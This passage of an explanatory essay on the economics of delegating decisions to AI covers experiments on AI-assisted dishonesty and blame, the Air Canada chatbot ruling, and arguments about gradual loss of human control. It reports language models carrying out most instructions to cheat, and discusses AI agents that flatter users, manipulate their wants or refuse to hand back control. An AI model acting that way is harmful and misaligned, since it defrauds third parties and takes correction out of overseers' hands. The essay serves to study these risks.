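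Now suppose the manager can pay 3 for a program that would sell the same policy to the same customer. She gains 10 from the sale, so if she would feel guilt worth only 2 and expects blame worth only 3, using the program leaves her 2 better off, and she has not delegated too much by her own benchmark. She has still delegated too much by society's benchmark, because the customer's loss of 30 and the program's cost of 3 exceed her gain of 10 by 23, even before counting guilt and blame.

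If the sale were worth 15 to her, she would have made it without the program and come out 2 ahead. With the program she comes out 7 ahead. The customer is no worse off than before, and society loses only the extra 3. Escaping blame therefore does the most damage where guilt or blame would otherwise have stopped people from acting.

### A die and a dial

The best evidence that delegating to AI can make people more comfortable with dishonesty comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025). Participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

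In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. Some of those with a program wrote rules stating which number to report for each roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports, one honest, one sometimes inflated and one always six. The rest gave it a goal by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
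|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing rules for the program | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train it | about 50% |
| By setting a goal | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out what they want. To cheat by writing rules, someone has to tell the program to report a six when the die shows a one. With the dial, they only have to turn it toward profit and can let the program misreport the roll.

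Some participants may not have realised that turning the dial would make the program lie. The researchers got similar results when they relabelled the dial's two ends, and a separate group correctly predicted what a program trained on each set of examples would do. These checks make a misunderstanding less likely, but someone who turned the dial slightly toward profit may still not have thought of it as cheating.

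In the second study, 801 people did the same tasks, but those with a program could choose whether to use it. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when they could instruct the program vaguely. About half delegated no matter how they had to instruct it, and those who did were about as dishonest as in the first study. So vague instructions made cheating easier for people who delegated, but didn't seem to be why they delegated.

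Some firms use programs that work like the dial. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, accusing it of enabling landlords to fix prices. A landlord who uses such software to raise revenue never has to propose a deal to a competitor.

### Agents that don't refuse

People usually instruct a language model in words, as they would an employee. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, close to the share who cheated by writing rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, which was closer to real life, participants reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and people to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

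The machine agents followed instructions to cheat more often than the human agents did. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. In the tax task, the models carried out about 60% on average. Human agents carried out 25–40% of such instructions across the two tasks, even though they earned more if they complied.

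Managers may therefore find it easier to get something dishonest done by AI than by employees. If 100 managers asked for full cheating in the die task, about 95 would get it from these models, but at most about 40 from people. Using AI instead of employees could therefore increase cheating even if managers were no more dishonest than before.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong. Such bans are hard to use widely because someone has to foresee each way of cheating.

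All four models are far behind today's, so the exact rates are out of date. Newer models may refuse more often. Of the four, GPT-4 was the oldest and the easiest to stop with a warning.

### Do machines take the blame?

People would have a stronger motive to delegate to AI if delegating made others blame them less. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with puzzles whose results determined another participant's pay. Each of the 149 participants could use their own answers or an agent's. For some, the agent was another participant, and for others it was a program that made as many mistakes as people did. The person whose pay was at stake could raise or cut the decision-maker's earnings by up to €4.

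After a wrong answer, people who had used the program got €0.44 more on average than people who had relied on their own work. With a human agent instead of the program, the difference was €0.10 and not statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people avoid punishment. But they don't report testing whether the €0.44 is reliably larger than the €0.10, and a rough calculation from their figures suggests that the gap between the two differences could easily be due to chance.

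The participants didn't take much advantage of this leniency, if it was real. They delegated to the program 56% of the time and to a person 46% of the time, but this difference could also be due to chance. People delegated more if they thought they had made more mistakes, which is a good reason to delegate.

Other experiments find little difference between people and machines. In Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018), an unfair split went ahead only if both decision-makers chose it. The second was either a person or a computer that copied earlier human choices. People felt about equally guilty and were about equally selfish in both cases. But they also weren't significantly more selfish with a human partner than when deciding alone, so the experiment may have been too small to detect such effects.

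Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied advice instead of delegation. Participants could pay to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished selfish behavior less if an adviser had recommended it and more if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from a person or an AI, although participants held people more responsible for following an AI's advice than for following a person's.

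Delegating to AI may therefore shift some of the blame, but these experiments don't show that it shifts more than delegating to a person would. The clearest evidence that delegating to a machine can shift any blame is still Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment with a die.

### When a machine attracts blame

Using a machine can also make people look worse. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl in which people could hand a decision that affected someone else to a person or to a program that behaved exactly as people had. Only 27% chose the program. Impartial observers gave larger rewards to those who chose a person, whatever the outcome. The later experiment with Feier found the opposite, with people who delegated to a machine getting slightly more than those who delegated to a person.

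Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people dislike machines making moral decisions, for example in medicine and law. Leib and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility for a decision chose human advisers over algorithms. Fear of blame can therefore lead people to delegate too little to machines. A hospital might leave a decision to its doctors even if an AI would make fewer mistakes, because it expects patients to be angrier about a machine's mistakes.

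When an automated system fails, the blame may fall on the nearest person, even an operator who had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish worries that the operator can absorb the blame in a way that protects the system and the company behind it.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver was at fault: her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed a job in which it was easy to stop paying attention, and federal investigators had criticised the company for doing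 too little to keep its drivers alert.

The crumple zone gives a worker who is the nearest person to an AI's mistake reason to delegate less or check more. It may give her employer reason to delegate more, because the employer keeps the savings while she takes the blame. She is then like the partner in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, except that she may gain nothing from the decision.

### Air Canada's chatbot

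In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline tried to shift responsibility to its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow applications after the trip, and it refused to refund the difference.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The airline also pointed out that another page of the site gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason Moffatt should have known to trust one part of the site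 over another.

The ruling is a useful example but a weak precedent, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. It also doesn't show that Air Canada introduced the chatbot to escape blame. An airline has ordinary reasons to want cheaper customer service, and Air Canada may have thought of this defence only after Moffatt complained.

### From the laboratory to firms

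The experiments are better evidence about what can happen than about how often it happens in business. Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to different ways of instructing a program, so the method of instruction probably caused the difference in honesty. But someone who cheated on every roll gained only about 25 cents, and the die task had no obvious victim. A firm can gain far more by cheating, but it also has more to lose, because its customers can leave and regulators can fine it.

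The effect of vague goals probably applies best to software that managers instruct similarly, such as a pricing program given revenue as its only goal. For a manager who types requests to a language model, the figure of about 25% from the written instructions is a better guide than the 85% who cheated with the dial.

There is much less support for the claim that firms adopt AI to escape blame. Participants didn't delegate more when they could instruct the program vaguely, and in both the die and tax experiments, 74% said they would rather do the task themselves in future. To test this on firms, researchers could compare how much they use AI for popular and unpopular decisions that it handles equally well, such as approving and rejecting insurance claims. If firms used AI more for the unpopular ones, that would suggest they wanted to avoid blame as well as save money.

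Delegating to AI could also make it easier to establish who was responsible. Köbis and colleagues point out that it may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A manager can hint to an employee over lunch that the numbers should look better, and later deny it. If she types the same hint to an AI, the firm may have a record of her exact words.

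## Which results carry over to handing control to AI, and where does the comparison fail?

In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields installed software that took over most of its shop managers' decisions, though the managers kept their jobs. The software told shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) quotes the chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, who said the shop manager's job was now "to execute the plan – not to plan".

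The models of excessive automation in the earlier sections describe firms that replace workers. None of them covers a firm that keeps all its staff and lets AI make their decisions. Applying the models to such a firm is an unproven extrapolation.

### If nobody loses a job

| Why firms automate or delegate too much | Does this still apply if staff keep their jobs and pay? |
|---|---|
| Taxes favour machines over people | Only when the firm is choosing whether to pay for more hours of human work |
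| Wages are above workers' next best option | Only in the same case |
| Displaced workers can't borrow | No, because nobody loses pay |
| Laid-off workers buy less | No, for the same reason |
| Managers misjudge the technology | Yes |
| Outsiders bear part of the harm from errors | Yes |
| Firms ignore what training is worth to others | Yes |

The tax bias carries over if the firm has to hire someone to check the AI. Suppose a checker costs 20 before tax and prevents errors that would cost the firm 22. With a 25.5% tax on labour, the checker costs 25.1, so the firm doesn't hire one, even though the work is worth more than the 20 it costs before tax. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that employers of people also have to follow minimum-wage and safety rules, while few equivalent rules apply to AI. But if the firm would employ the same people for the same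 hours anyway, it owes the same tax whether or not they check the AI, so the bias disappears.

Competition could push firms to delegate even without layoffs. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to rivals that let AI make faster decisions. Customers may gain what the slower firms lose, as they did when railways took business from canals, so this alone isn't inefficient. Delegation becomes excessive if the faster firms also harm people who aren't their customers, for example by skipping checks that would have protected them.

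The training argument carries over most directly. A shop manager who follows instructions on a screen doesn't learn to plan a day's baking. If she later opens her own bakery or joins another chain, she and her new employer bear part of the loss, which Mrs. Fields has little reason to take into account. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the loss can begin early, because people and firms stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. The evidence for this version of the argument is thin, though, because the payroll data on young workers are about lost jobs, and studies of whether people lose skills while keeping their jobs have mixed results.

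### Why better AI may not end the complaint

Much better machines would remove the objection to so-so automation, because the savings would outgrow the harm to workers. Concerns about control may remain, because firms will hand more decisions to better AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm makes 100 decisions a week. A mediocre AI is worth using for 10 of them and gains the firm 1 on each. An excellent AI is worth using for 90 and gains 20 on each. Suppose also that handing over decisions harms others, for example because fewer people learn to make them. The table shows two ways the harm could grow.

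| | Mediocre AI | Excellent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the firm | 10 | 1,800 |
| Harm, if each decision adds 5 | 50 | 450 |
| Harm, if it grows with the square of the number of decisions | 30 | 2,430 |

If each decision does the same harm, the excellent AI is well worth having and the so-so argument still applies. If the harm grows faster than the number of decisions, the better AI does more damage overall. This could happen if handing over the first ten decisions leaves plenty of people with enough practice to step in, but handing over the last ten takes work from the only people who still can.

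The knowledge-collapse model follows this second pattern, since the harm outweighs the benefits once AI is very accurate, according to MIT. Nobody has measured which pattern fits real firms.

### What the automation models leave out

In the task model, a machine does the same task as the worker it replaces, but an AI agent may pursue something its user didn't intend. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how this affects the first welfare theorem, a standard result that competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem requires a price for everything that matters, and Perrier argues that it also assumes people choose for themselves, which is no longer true when an AI chooses for them.

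Suppose one holiday is worth 100 to a customer and another is worth 90. Her AI agent rates them at 95 and 98, so it books the second and she loses 10. Perrier shows that her loss can't be more than twice the agent's largest misjudgment. Here that misjudgment is 8, so she can't lose more than 16. The guarantee is useful only if the misjudgments are small for every option. An agent that searches a million holidays is more likely to find one it badly overrates.

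Human employees have their own aims too, and Perrier accepts that problems like this are ordinary market failures, but he claims that AI will make them much more common.

Control also has no natural unit to tax. A government could charge a firm 5 for each automated hour, but a tax on each automated decision would charge the same for approving an order for paper clips as for approving a merger. Perrier suggests taxing companies whose AI manipulates what customers want, by an amount equal to the harm it does. To set the tax, a regulator would have to know how much a customer's wants had changed and how much the change had harmed her. His version of the theorem also holds if laws protect people's control instead of putting a price on it, which seems more practical.

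Mistakes may take longer to appear when a company hands judgment to AI than when it automates a factory. Tesla could count the cars leaving its factory each week, but a company that lets AI choose its research projects may not know for ten years whether the AI chose badly.

By then the company may have nobody left who can make the decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives lost skills as one reason handing control to AI could become irreversible. He adds that removing AI from many connected organisations would be expensive, and that an AI in control might not agree to give it back.

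Whether people can reverse a decision affects whether they should make it. Suppose letting AI decide has an 80% chance of gaining 10 a year and a 20% chance of losing 60 a year, and people learn which after one year. Over ten years, they gain 68 on average if they can go back to deciding for themselves, but lose 40 if they can't. A firm that understood this would pay to keep people who could take over from the AI. But if every firm expects to hire such people from its rivals when it needs them, there may be none left to hire.

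The benchmark may also be incomplete. The tax and borrowing models express the gains from better policy as a percentage increase in consumption. By that measure, a town whose elected council runs the buses is no better off than one where AI runs equally good buses and residents can't change the routes. Perrier's measure of welfare also includes people's rights and the institutions they live under.

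An economist could reply that self-government is one of the things people value, so the usual measure could include it. Perrier answers that AI may also affect what people value. If the AI that runs the buses persuades residents that they don't want a say, a measure based on what they want will show no loss.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer a way to measure control. Their model, developed at the research organisation RAND, tracks the number, size and membership of decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A coalition is minimal if it would lose this power whenever any one member left.

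A board of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members can settle a decision. If an AI system takes one seat, only four of those coalitions are still all human, although people hold four of the five seats. A second AI member leaves one all-human coalition. A third leaves none, and the AI systems can then outvote the people.

People can lose control in this way when they leave the group that decides or when AI joins it. They can also lose it when AI chooses which options they consider. If an AI cuts 200 job applicants to a shortlist of three, a board of five people still casts all the votes, but the AI has made most of the choice. Boudreaux considers this the hardest kind of control to notice, because people never see what the AI left out.

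He suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI makes. These measures alone can't establish that people have delegated too much. A manager who never overrides a program may have stopped thinking, or she may have checked its advice and found it good. People also often do worse when they overrule an algorithm, as most of the judges in the bail study did, so less human control isn't always over-delegation.

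Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as one minimal coalition that can settle every decision. A human dictator would fit this definition just as well as an AI would. They recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as elected government and the military, and regular checks that organisations can still return decisions to people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest case that people could hand too much control to AI. They start from two reasons institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. That dependence gives even undemocratic governments some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

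If AI does these jobs, that reason weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might likewise have less reason to listen to voters. The comparison shows only a tendency, since Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil.

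Acemoglu made the related point in his 2021 essay that automation makes workers less indispensable and so weakens them in politics as well as at work. A strike is a much weaker threat if the factory can run without the strikers. According to Fortune (2026), he describes shared prosperity in his new book as the "main promise" that held liberal democracy together, and says this promise broke down in the move to a postindustrial economy.

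Acemoglu's argument is about automation, while Kulveit and colleagues combine automation with delegation, which can weaken people in a different way. Workers who keep their jobs but no longer make decisions can still strike if the firm needs their labour. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can refuse to carry out an illegal order. But an army could keep every soldier on its payroll and still remove the soldiers' important check on the government by letting AI control the weapons.

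Remedies for lost pay can further reduce people's control. If the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income, people can afford what they need. But they come to depend on the government for income, while it no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues warn that solving the economic problem this way places a greater burden on the political system just as that system comes under pressure.

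"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that handing control to AI bit by bit could end in permanent loss of human control, and possibly in human extinction, even if every AI system does what its immediate user asks. It proposes measuring AI's share of major decisions, requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue, but says such limits would at best delay this outcome. Limits reduce what AI could produce, so companies have reason to evade them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind those that don't.

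This argument from history and incentives describes pressures in one direction. It includes no estimate of how strong they are or how strongly people would resist once they noticed.

### Misaligned AI or powerful people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on one of two more familiar dangers. Either the AI is misaligned, meaning it doesn't pursue what people want, or a small group of people ends up with most of the power.

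His main economic objection is that losing wages doesn't mean losing all income. If AI systems earn no wages, the income goes to the humans who own the machines. Those owners could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax the proceeds. Most people might own very little, so he accepts that economic power could become extremely concentrated. But he doesn't see why the owners and political leaders would lose control too, since they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

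Davidson guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is a tenth as likely as one of the two familiar dangers. He also objects to treating every transfer of decisions as a loss, because refusing to let AI decide could be a serious mistake if it were wiser than people and wanted what was good for them. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, though this is less reassuring if people are losing the skills they need to respond.

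Kulveit replied that AI can do what its developer wants without serving humanity as a whole. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, not the people who nominally run it. Britain collects taxes in the king's name, for example, but the king has little say in how the government spends them. If AI systems served a president personally, the result would be closer to a dictatorship.

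Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and executed Charles I, and later kings gave up powers with that in mind. The history supports Kulveit's claim that someone can keep a title after losing control, but it's a poor example of losing control without noticing.

Davidson's best argument against his own view is closer to the economics of over-delegation. If customers prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells them unwelcome truths, companies have reason to sell the flattering kind, even if they know how to build the other. Leaders might then never get the warnings that his main argument relies on. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected but still thought the outcome unlikely, partly because companies would want truthful AI for their own use.

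Losing any say in how society works may be about as bad for a person whether an AI or a few powerful people took it away, but the remedy depends heavily on which of them did. Better alignment could make AI follow its owners' wishes more closely, which wouldn't help anyone whose interests the owners ignored.

### When headquarters should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain why moving decisions away from the people on the spot can be efficient. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. For example, a café manager knows what her neighbourhood likes. If she can't pass that knowledge on, she should control the café, because control gives her more to gain from learning.

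Now suppose AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters. Headquarters can coordinate several cafés, but the managers have less reason to learn if they no longer control them. Let *λ* be how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. Let *α* be the share of that effort's value, without coordination, that she could get on her own. With two cafés, central control is better whenever

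*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

If she could get 20% of the value on her own, central control is better when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central control may also be better below that level if headquarters' own contribution matters enough.

Headquarters can also handle only so much information. With *N* similar cafés, of which it can coordinate *K*, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

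With 100 cafés and the same 20%, *λ* has to exceed about 2.4 for centralising to be the better choice if headquarters can coordinate 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if AI lets it coordinate them all. A chain may therefore be right to centralise after buying better AI, even if it was right not to before.

Some decisions should stay local. A rover on Mars, for example, can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Other decisions may need to stay with people, who may still judge rare cases better than AI. The law may also require a human decision, or people may want one, as they might in court.

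Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite Walmart, which linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers decide what each store sold. The share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. This decline fits the model, but large chains also grew for other reasons, and most of the decline came before modern AI.

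In the model, a change is an improvement if managers and headquarters together produce more. This measure accounts for managers having less reason to learn, but not for harm to outsiders or to democracy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss the political risks separately. Larger firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI selects and summarises the news can influence what voters know. People may also invest less in education if they expect to make fewer decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether the people who gain power have to answer to anyone else.
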